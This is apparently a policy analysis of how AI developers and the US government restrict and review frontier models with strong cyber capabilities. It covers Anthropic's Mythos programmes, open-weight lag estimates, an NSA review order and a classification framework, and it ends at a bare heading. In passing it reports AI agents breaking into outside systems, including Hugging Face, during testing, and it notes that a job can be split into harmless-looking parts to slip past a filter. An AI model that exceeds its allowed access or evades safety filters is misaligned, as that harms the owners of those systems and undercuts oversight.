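Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, Anthropic gave access only to a small group of vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the programme's size at more than $100 million and says its stated purpose is to "secure the world's most critical software". The organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as good.

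Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy were not the reason it withheld general release. Someone who had read only the policy could not have predicted the restriction or worked out what would end it.

The partners' advantage soon shrank. At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Those results are practically the same, given so few attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

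*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* explains that the two models, released in June, were the same model with different limits. Fable 5 went on general sale. A filter passed high-risk requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Solakuti's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5*. Mythos 5 lacked those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Anthropic reserved it for a small group of partners.

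With the split, Anthropic no longer had to choose between selling a model to everyone and withholding it. But the public's protection now depended on the filter, and attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. An attacker can get past a filter that is too loose by breaking a job into harmless-looking parts, while one that is too strict gives a maintainer checking their own code answers from a weaker model. Fable 5's safeguards were too strict in biology, and Anthropic later changed them to reduce false alarms.

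The Commerce Department's June export order interrupted access to both models. After restoring access, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and then, on November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again the same model. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos, whereas seven months earlier access was limited to a closed group of partners. Anthropic still decides which applicants to accept.

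OpenAI varies its restrictions according to who the user is. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. Verified users get fewer refusals when doing security work. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, for users who passed further checks.

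Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving a few organisations access to its strongest model, while OpenAI meant its programme for many more people from the start. A freelance researcher or a small hospital's only security employee has a better chance of getting access under OpenAI's approach. However, OpenAI has weaker control, because an identity check reveals little about what someone intends and criminals can steal a verified account. Anthropic can watch a small group more closely, but keeping the group small means leaving out many honest defenders. The two approaches have become more similar now that Mythos access is open to applications.

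### An open-weight developer removes hacking data

Filters and identity checks are of little use to a developer that publishes its model's weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing cyberattack material from its training before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

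The removal had a small effect compared with the model's overall progress. It reduced the new model's gain over Kimi K3 from 57.5 percentage points to 48, or by about a sixth. If the score is a simple success rate, the model fails 19% of the time instead of 9.5%, which makes little difference to an attacker who can try again.

This method has two limits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks. General programming skill also carries over to hacking, because understanding how a program handles memory goes a long way toward understanding how to break it. K3.1 Pro is strong at programming, as Moonshot intended. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, against 58.2% for Astra.

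Moonshot still deserves some credit for measuring the danger and publishing the result. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account frank and unusual for a model launch, but also pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights came out. The weights came out on November 4, and from then on anyone could also retrain the model on the missing material, much of which is public.

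An outside test suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept much of its hacking ability after the removal. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Neither finished the institute's hardest network. The results don't contradict Moonshot's figures, because these tests involve whole intrusions, whereas Moonshot had tried to reduce the model's ability to write exploits. But even after Moonshot had deliberately weakened its model at hacking, the model roughly matched one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

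### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company's restrictions on a closed model's capability can work only until an open-weight model has the same capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

To get this figure, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch's general capabilities index that concentrates on cybersecurity. The general index combines results from many tests, even though few models have taken all of them. It gives each model m a capability C and each test t a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is then

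score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known results at once. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale, as long as results from other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 160 is not a percentage.

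The best open-weight model in the comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the closed models on either side of it:

| Model | Weights | Cyber ECI | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 157 | March 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 160 | Best open-weight model in October 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 162 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 165 | April 2026 |
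| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 171 | Leading in October 2026 |

GLM-5.3 scores between the best closed models of March and April, six to seven months before October. The range reflects the dates of those neighbouring models, not a statistical margin of error. A three-point change in GLM-5.3's score would put it level with GPT-5.4 or past GPT-5.5, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

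The estimate also came out a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. AISI's comparison implies a delay of about five months, from Mythos 5 in June to the K3.1 Pro weights in November. The institute's July estimate, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, was 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. These methods differ enough that their rough agreement makes the estimates more credible. But they all measure the delay from the release of a closed model, so they leave out models that a company has built but not announced.

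Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in calling the debate moot, because half a year is long enough to repair many serious flaws, and Project Glasswing only ever offered defenders a head start. The newsletter is right that a restriction will fail if it assumes permanent control. A company that withholds a model should therefore plan for what its partners will do in the next five or six months and what everyone else will need after that.

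### Should companies make these decisions?

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They have the weights, the training records, unreleased versions, and usage logs that show how customers try to misuse the models. They can also act quickly. OpenAI told the public that Astra might be Critical less than a day after reaching that conclusion, and Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview without waiting for a regulation. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a restriction that took a year to impose would come after the ability to carry out cyberattacks had spread.

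But much of that knowledge can be shared. AISI tested Mythos Preview thoroughly once Anthropic gave it access, and agreements with CAISI serve a similar purpose in the United States. The developer's knowledge is a strong reason to involve it in measuring a model, but a weaker reason to let it alone decide how much risk other people should bear. The developer's speed is harder to replace, so a sensible rule could let companies restrict a model at once and have someone else review the decision afterwards.

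A company deciding whether to restrict a model has a conflict of interest, because it also makes money from selling the model. The frameworks reflect this pressure. OpenAI's allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's latest policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Such clauses have a reasonable basis, since one company's restraint does little good if customers buy the same ability elsewhere. But they also mean that the least careful developer can weaken the others' promises.

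Commercial interest can also lead companies to exaggerate how dangerous their models are, because calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its abilities. Epoch AI describes sceptics who suspected Anthropic of this, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and caused no catastrophe after its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence, since OpenAI had its own safeguards and attackers may take months to adopt a new tool. Defenders of company discretion can answer that the restraint was expensive, because Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months and OpenAI paused a large training run. Still, outsiders would find such decisions easier to trust if the companies had set the conditions for them in advance.

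The companies' scales are also incompatible. A model might be unable to find a single zero-day but still help thousands of unskilled criminals exploit flaws that their victims have not yet patched. Google DeepMind might reasonably place that model at its critical level, which depends on expected harm. OpenAI could not call it Critical, because that level requires attacks on hardened targets. It is also unclear what counts as "hardened", since OpenAI and Irregular seemed to disagree over whether Astra had beaten such a target. A hospital choosing between Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra could learn from Epoch's index that they are equally strong at cyber, but not from the developers' ratings.

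Having several scales has some merit because nobody yet knows the best way to rate a model. A single official scale adopted in 2025 would probably have relied on tests that are now too easy. The companies could keep their own levels and still report results on a few shared tests, run with the same computing budget and number of attempts, so that outsiders could convert one scale into another.

Unequal access among defenders may be the hardest problem to fix. A company that picks trusted partners will tend to choose large, well-known organisations, which already have the best security teams. The usual reply is that everyone benefits when those partners repair widely used software, which is partly true because a small bank gets the same browser update as a large one.

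But a repair protects only those who have installed it, and attackers can use it to find the original flaw. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes in Firefox's public source code into working attacks before the updates reached users. The attacks covered six releases and cost about $1,000 each. As the trusted partners repair more flaws, they publish more of these clues, and organisations that are slow to update face the greatest danger. Wider access to strong models would help the firms that look after a hospital's computers, even if the hospital lacks the staff to use the models itself. Developers could also give software makers more time and money to deliver fixes quickly, which would protect people who never apply to any programme.

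## How the US government designates and reviews a model

A company's own rating binds only that company. The federal government makes a separate judgment under section 3 of the June order, which is about 300 words long (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The order leaves most practical details to a framework that the White House has kept private, so a developer has to work out the process from the order, press reports and officials' dealings with other companies.

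### What section 3 provides

President Trump nearly signed a stricter order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on May 20, described a draft under which developers would voluntarily share their models at least 90 days before public release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and others on it, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks called the shorter period in the final order "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

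The final order replaced the draft's minimum of 90 days before public release with a period of "up to 30 days". That period counts back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get early access, usually to strengthen their defences. If a developer wants several power companies to have the model for a month before it goes on sale, the government's 30 days would come before that month, so officials could have the model two months before the public. A developer that plans no partner stage has no clear date to count from. News reports often shorten the rule to "30 days before release", which leaves out this difference.

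Section 3(a) requires Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, takes "maintain" to mean that officials will update the process as models improve, and contrasts its secrecy with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, points out that officials could widen or narrow the review without telling or consulting the public.

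Officials will need to update the test, since public cyber tests become too easy within months. Deciding whether to raise the threshold is harder. A fixed threshold would cover more models every month, until it included many that are already widely available. A threshold that rose with the best models would keep the list short, but it would drop older models that could still break into a hospital's network. Outsiders can't tell which kind of threshold the NSA has chosen.

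The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and, as appropriate, others at the Pentagon. Strictly read, this means setting the threshold, not judging a particular model. Cooley reads it as letting the director designate models too, which is probably what the president intended, because somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

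Section 3(b) covers the voluntary framework, which officials were to design with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development meets the designation, give the government early access to a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The section gives no official the job of approving a release and attaches no consequence to a worrying result. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute a model.

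### The agencies and their jobs

Six offices share the work, and the table gives each one's role under the order. The least familiar is probably the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian government networks and helps companies that run essential services.

| Office | Secret test and threshold | Voluntary framework | Clearinghouse for software flaws |
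|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Helps build the test | Helps design it | Leads |
| NSA | Helps build the test; its director decides | Helps design it | Advises |
| CISA | Helps build the test; advises on the decision | Helps design it | Advises |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on the test and the decision | Advises | Advises |
| President's science adviser | Advises on the test and the decision | Advises | No stated role |
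| Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Advises on the test | Advises | No stated role |

Commerce has a surprisingly small part, given that its testing centre, CAISI, was already at work. On May 5, four weeks before the order, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements cover evaluation before and after release and let developers supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* adds that they allow testing in classified environments. Yet the order does not include Commerce among the officials the NSA director must consult before deciding. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's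 analysis, stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

The NSA has advantages as a tester because its staff know how intrusions into well-defended networks work and can use classified information to judge whether a model's attack would succeed against a foreign government or an American one. Critics object mainly to the lack of public accountability. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to give this work to civilians, argues that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

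The NSA may also want to use the models it rates. On June 5, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on adopting AI for national security work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". It also has the NSA's AI Security Center help developers protect their data centres, which could include joint testing. A model that scores highly on the NSA's test would also be useful to the agency's own hackers. The framework's conditions on "use" should specify whether the agency may put a model to work during the review or only examine it, but they are unpublished, so a developer outside the process can't check.

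The clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, handles software flaws and plays no part in designating models. It exists because capable models can find flaws faster than people can repair them. If five companies point their models at the same free software library, its volunteer maintainers may receive five reports of the same flaw and others of flaws that don't exist. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate who scans what, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute them. Trusted partners with early access to a covered model could create the same problem if they find more flaws than maintainers can repair before release.

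The White House (2026) announced GOLD EAGLE in July, after the order's July 2 deadline, but said it was already receiving reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm alert, describes it as jointly managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that CISA and the Treasury launched software in August to screen and organise the reports.

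GOLD EAGLE is further along than much of the order, but its resources are uncertain. The White House says the program relies on existing powers and money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it in the 2027 budget. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted in July that the announcement did not explain how companies would join or how the government would protect sensitive reports. A central store of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a hacker, and the Congressional Research Service warns that holding such information in federal systems could attract attacks.

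### A framework finished in private

Officials began reviewing models before they had a framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9. On July 21, Google said that it had given the government early access to the model 3.5 Flash Cyber.

In late June, Quartz (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to give CAISI early access, and that officials were pressing it to sign one. Meta said it expected to reach an agreement, and TechRadar's headline quotes it as saying *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. These agreements are separate from the June order's framework, although The Next Web (2026) presents them as part of it. Companies had signed them before Trump issued the order,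 when the framework didn't yet exist. A company could have an agreement with CAISI and decline the review under the order, or accept the review without having an agreement.

By the end of July the framework was nearly ready, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process, the meaning of "frontier model" and whether the system was truly voluntary among the open questions. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1 and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three.

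The next day, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Meta had now joined the discussions, but its attendance does not mean it signed an agreement with CAISI.

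The work may not have been complete. Forlini described the document at the meeting as the "current draft" and said it was unclear whether that version was final. More than a week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was still settling what NIST and CISA would do in evaluating models. The official's statement may be accurate about the document, but it doesn't show that the agencies were ready to carry it out. Outsiders also could not compare the document with what the order required.

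The White House then decided not to publish the framework, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on August 4, citing three people familiar with the discussions. The order classifies the test but not the framework. Asked about this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

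The administration has not given a detailed reason for the secrecy. It could reasonably withhold details of how officials store a model, since they might help someone steal the weights. That risk would not justify withholding the definition of a covered model, the names of the offices that review it or the procedure for choosing trusted partners. The administration could also publish what happens to a model that crosses the threshold without revealing the threshold itself.

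Few outsiders can see how much access the government has, either. The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Wanting access to every model makes sense for testing, because the agency has to measure a model before it knows whether the model meets the threshold. But the order provides for early access only to covered frontier models, a much smaller group. Conner reported on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished.

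### What a developer would meet

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, gives the most detailed press account of the framework, based on several people briefed on the White House meetings. Nolan adds some details from a source of her own. The next table separates what the order provides, what journalists have reported, and what remains unknown.

| Step | Written in the order | Reported by the press | Unknown |
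|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks whether its model is covered | It may ask while the model is in development | Covered models are closed-source, state-of-the-art and pose national security risks | What the last two conditions mean |
| The NSA tests the model | The test is classified and measures advanced cyber capabilities | The NSA wants access to "all" models | The tasks, the threshold and the effort put into elicitation |
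| The developer learns the result | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Nothing specific | Whether the developer can object |
| The developer hands the model over | It may do so for up to 30 days before partners get the model | Officials want a version close to release, kept in a high-security environment with access logs | The full security and confidentiality terms |
| Officials review the model | No procedure | Officials from several offices take part | What they look for, and who settles disagreements |
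| Trusted partners get access | The developer and the government select them together | Nobody has named them | Whether foreign governments qualify |
| The developer releases the model | No approval step | Officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages | What officials do if they find a serious danger |

The reported definition doesn't quite match the order's. Under section 3(a), a model is covered if it crosses a threshold of cyber capability, whether or not its developer keeps the weights private. The reported framework requires private weights and replaces the measured threshold with two vague phrases. Campus Technology's account is closer to the order because it describes the covered models as having state-of-the-art *cybersecurity* capabilities. The framework may apply the NSA's threshold and then exclude open-weight models, in which case an open-weight model could meet the order's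 definition and still fall outside the review.

"State-of-the-art" would also tie the definition to whatever the best models can do at the time. A model could leave the category because a competitor released a better one, even though its own ability to attack a company's network had not changed.

Asking for a nearly finished version gives testers a better idea of what the public will receive and spares companies from sending in every experiment. But by then the company may have used the model internally for months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and Nolan reports that one of the models involved was unreleased. A review in the last month before launch would come too late to prevent such an accident.

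Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but it is unclear whose employees this means. Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff. That would seriously burden a company that uses its newest model in its daily work, though it would partly address the danger of internal use. The sentence could also refer to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders. A company deciding whether to volunteer would need to know which reading is right.

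Whether companies can share models with foreign governments affects what the public learns, because much of the public evidence on American models' hacking ability comes from Britain's AISI. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents such sharing. If it does, Britain might have to wait until release to test the models. Axios asked the European Union and Britain about the framework, but the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

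A developer can refuse to hand over its model, but it can't refuse the NSA's designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed this out on the day Trump signed the order. The designation has no legal effect under the order itself, but it might matter to an official deciding whether to use some other power against the model.

### Who loses from the secrecy

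Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories include Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. The groups accept that national security may justify withholding some parts, but they want the standards, requirements, structure and operational details published, partly because Congress is writing its own rules for these models. They also warn that early access gives the government the power to deny or restrict the public's access to a model.

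Their commercial argument is that sharing rules only with the largest companies helps those companies stay ahead. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. However, Forlini's sources mention "a variety of smaller companies" at the August meeting, and Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of open-source AI, also took part.

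A company inside the process can learn how much time to leave before a launch, how to store a model for review and what officials find alarming. It can also help write the terms, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did by commenting on the draft. A company outside has to guess at these things, which is probably a small disadvantage for a start-up whose models are nowhere near the threshold. The disadvantage is much larger for a developer six months behind the leaders, because its next model might be covered and it has to plan the release now.

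Developers of open-weight models could gain or lose from their exclusion. They avoid the review, and Axios reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, which could help a smaller company catch up. But some of these developers told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". This hasn't clearly happened yet. The government publishes no list of reviewed models, and a company would have little reason to advertise a finding that its model is dangerous at hacking. It could still mention a completed review in a sales pitch, though, and an open-weight developer might have no way to get one. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open weights don't know whether they may submit a model.

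The exclusion is harder to defend on security grounds, because the reported framework would not cover the Chinese open-weight models that many American officials worry about. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, on the large overlap between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Some experts told Axios that reviewing only closed models could give Chinese competitors an advantage.

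One practical argument for leaving open models out is that a Chinese developer is unlikely to give the NSA its model before release, and the agency can download it afterwards like anyone else. The administration has also considered other tools, including a trade blacklist and an official warning against using Chinese models. These might reduce American companies' use of the models, but a criminal who already has the weights could ignore them. The argument is weaker for American open-weight developers, who could submit a model before publishing it. The weeks before release are the government's only chance to ask them for a change, because nobody can recall published weights.

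### The Joint Commitment of September 29

The September accord between Trump and six AI companies, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, deals with a different problem from the June order, which is mostly about people using models to attack others. It followed a series of incidents in which companies' own models broke into outside systems during testing.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft attended the August meeting but is not among them. Besides the independent audits, the companies promised controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and oversight staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. An independent board committee is to review progress reports.

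A developer can't learn from these promises which models are covered or what the NSA's test contains. A company could keep every promise and still decline the review under the June order. But the accord might make the voluntary system work better, because auditors could check whether a company measures cyber capability properly, and a board committee might ask why executives had declined a government review.

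Much depends on whether the companies keep their promises, because the White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him comparing it to "a constitution, in a way". The comparison is poor because a constitution limits what those in power may do and lets others enforce those limits. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more modestly called the agreement "a start".

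In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* notes that the commitment leaves room for later federal legislation. A shared standard would be useful if outsiders could compare the audits. If each company chose its own auditor, method and summary, the results would be as hard to compare as the companies' existing ratings.

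### Does the voluntary system work as a licence?

The June order doesn't create a licence, which is official permission to do something otherwise unlawful, because it doesn't forbid the release of any model. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, argues that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" for what the president can do without Congress. His reason is that existing national security statutes offer no obvious basis for making companies submit their models.

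Critics call the system a licence because of how officials behave. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. In the weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend two models, OpenAI and Google gave the government early access to new ones, and officials pressed Meta to do the same. A company could reasonably conclude from this that it should cooperate.

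The order's wording gives a basis for the fear of reprisal. Section 3(c) doesn't stop officials from using another law, and section 5(a) preserves all of agencies' existing powers, including Commerce's power to control exports. Hogue-Spears may be right that no statute lets the government demand a model for testing, but officials can restrict where and to whom a company sells its model, and the company may volunteer for the review to avoid that.

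The threat of a forced suspension can push a company to accept a review even if the threat is neither explicit nor very likely to be carried out. Suppose a company thinks that declining the review raises its chance of a suspension by two percentage points, and that a suspension would cost it $500 million. Declining then has an expected cost of $10 million. The review may cost far less than that if it runs while the company is preparing its launch anyway. Sacks praised the 30-day period because it would not delay releases. A review that costs less is less of a burden, but it also takes less pressure to make a company accept it.

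Still, companies' participation is weak evidence of coercion. OpenAI and Anthropic had testing agreements with NIST before this order, and companies have ordinary reasons to want government testers, who may find dangers the company missed and can help reassure customers. The Congressional Research Service also lists closer security cooperation as a possible benefit, and more probing questions about a model's design and training data as a drawback. Meta's case is mixed too. It released its Muse Spark model in April without a CAISI agreement, and the pressure it faced in June consisted of requests and unfavourable news reports, with no known penalty.

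As a licensing system, the reported framework also has large gaps. It leaves out open models and probably most companies whose models are less advanced. But "de facto licence" fairly describes the incentives for the few companies with the strongest closed models. Such a developer knows that the government wants to see its model, recently forced a competitor to suspend two models, and does not have to explain how it rates models.

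These companies are in one respect worse off than they would be under a real licence. A licensing statute would normally state who decides, by what standard and how to appeal, and a company that met the standard would get a licence it could rely on. A developer that completes the voluntary review has no protection against an export order the following week. On this point, Thierer's complaint that the new system is likely to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's is persuasive. His claim that it will be more burdensome is hard to judge while its terms are secret.

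Voluntary programmes can also become hard to refuse without anyone issuing a rule. Consumer Finance Monitor says bank regulators may eventually mention GOLD EAGLE in their guidance on handling software flaws. Examiners could then question a bank for staying out, even though the programme is voluntary. Something similar could happen with model reviews if insurers, federal buyers or large customers began to ask for them.

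The clearest test of whether the review is voluntary would be for a developer to learn that its model is covered, decline the review and release the model anyway. The claim that the review is voluntary would be much more credible if officials did nothing, while a letter from Commerce within days would show that the critics were right. No such case has become public, but one could go unnoticed because the government doesn't name the covered models or the participating companies.

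## What classification guidance would have to specify

A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for federal review can't predict how officials would rate it or what the rating would lead to. Public classification guidance could settle both without revealing any test tasks. Its drafters would have to decide what to rate, how to measure it, how many levels to use, who sets the standard and who applies it, what each level triggers, when a rating expires, and how a developer can appeal.

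### The choices in order

Drafters could rate the weights by testing the model with its safeguards off, rate the model with its safeguards on, or rate the whole product, including its tools, its limits on computing and its checks on who may open an account. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so their weights would get one rating, but the two products would probably get different ratings.

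Both kinds of rating are useful. How well a developer must guard the weights should depend on what a thief could do with them, while conditions on who may buy the model should depend on what a buyer gets. For an open-weight model, the two are nearly the same. A harder case is a start-up that buys access to a developer's model and connects it to scanning tools and dozens of helper agents, because the result might be better at hacking than anything the developer tested. Either the start-up has to get its own product rated, or the developer has to test with very good tools from the beginning.

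Drafters could rate models by test scores, specific feats such as breaking into a hardened browser, expert judgment, or the amount of computing used in training. The Diffusion Rule's export entry on model weights set its threshold at 10^26 training operations because BIS considered computing a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer can calculate that figure before training starts, but it stays the same if the developer removes cyberattack material from the training data. Computing is therefore more useful as an easy way to decide which models to test than as the rating itself.

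Guidance that uses a test score would have to specify the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, because the score depends on all three. "Solves 60% of the tasks" could mean 60% at the first attempt or 60% at least once in ten attempts, and the second standard would cover much weaker models. IAPS, a think tank, pointed out in its response to the June order that the order leaves open which factors will determine the threshold.

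The number of levels should depend on how many different responses the government is prepared to make. If its only response is a 30-day review, two levels (covered and not covered) are enough. A third level makes sense only if it triggers another response, such as identity checks on buyers.

The June order has the NSA director set the threshold and, on the usual reading, apply it. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at Commerce, told a House committee in July that assessing models is CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). The NSA could find a model below its threshold while CAISI's assessment leads BIS to restrict exports of the same model. Both might be right by their own standards, but the developer would need to know which assessment counts for which purpose.

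The government has published almost nothing on the consequences of a model's rating. Hoefer (2026) observes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that no published standard links CAISI's findings to restrictions. Such a standard could be quite short. For instance, it might require a developer whose model reached a given level to protect the weights to a stated standard, verify users who want fewer refusals, and warn the maintainers of any software in which the model had found serious flaws.

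Every rating should expire, even one that finds a model fairly harmless. That finding can become wrong when somebody writes better tools for the model, and a finding that a model is dangerous can become pointless when an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken about five to seven months. Six months seems a reasonable maximum, with an earlier retest if the developer changes the model much. If a retest finds that an open-weight model is more dangerous than first rated, the new rating could only warn defenders, since nobody can withdraw the weights.

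An appeal is of little use to a developer if it takes longer than the review. The drafters could require a second team to rerun the test with new tasks within, say, ten days. Any restriction could stay in place during the appeal, and the developer could read the records of its own model's runs with sensitive details removed. The drafters would also have to decide who else may appeal, because a developer has no reason to contest a finding that its model isn't covered, but a hospital group or a rival company might have evidence that the model can do more than the test showed.

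### How often a threshold gives the wrong answer

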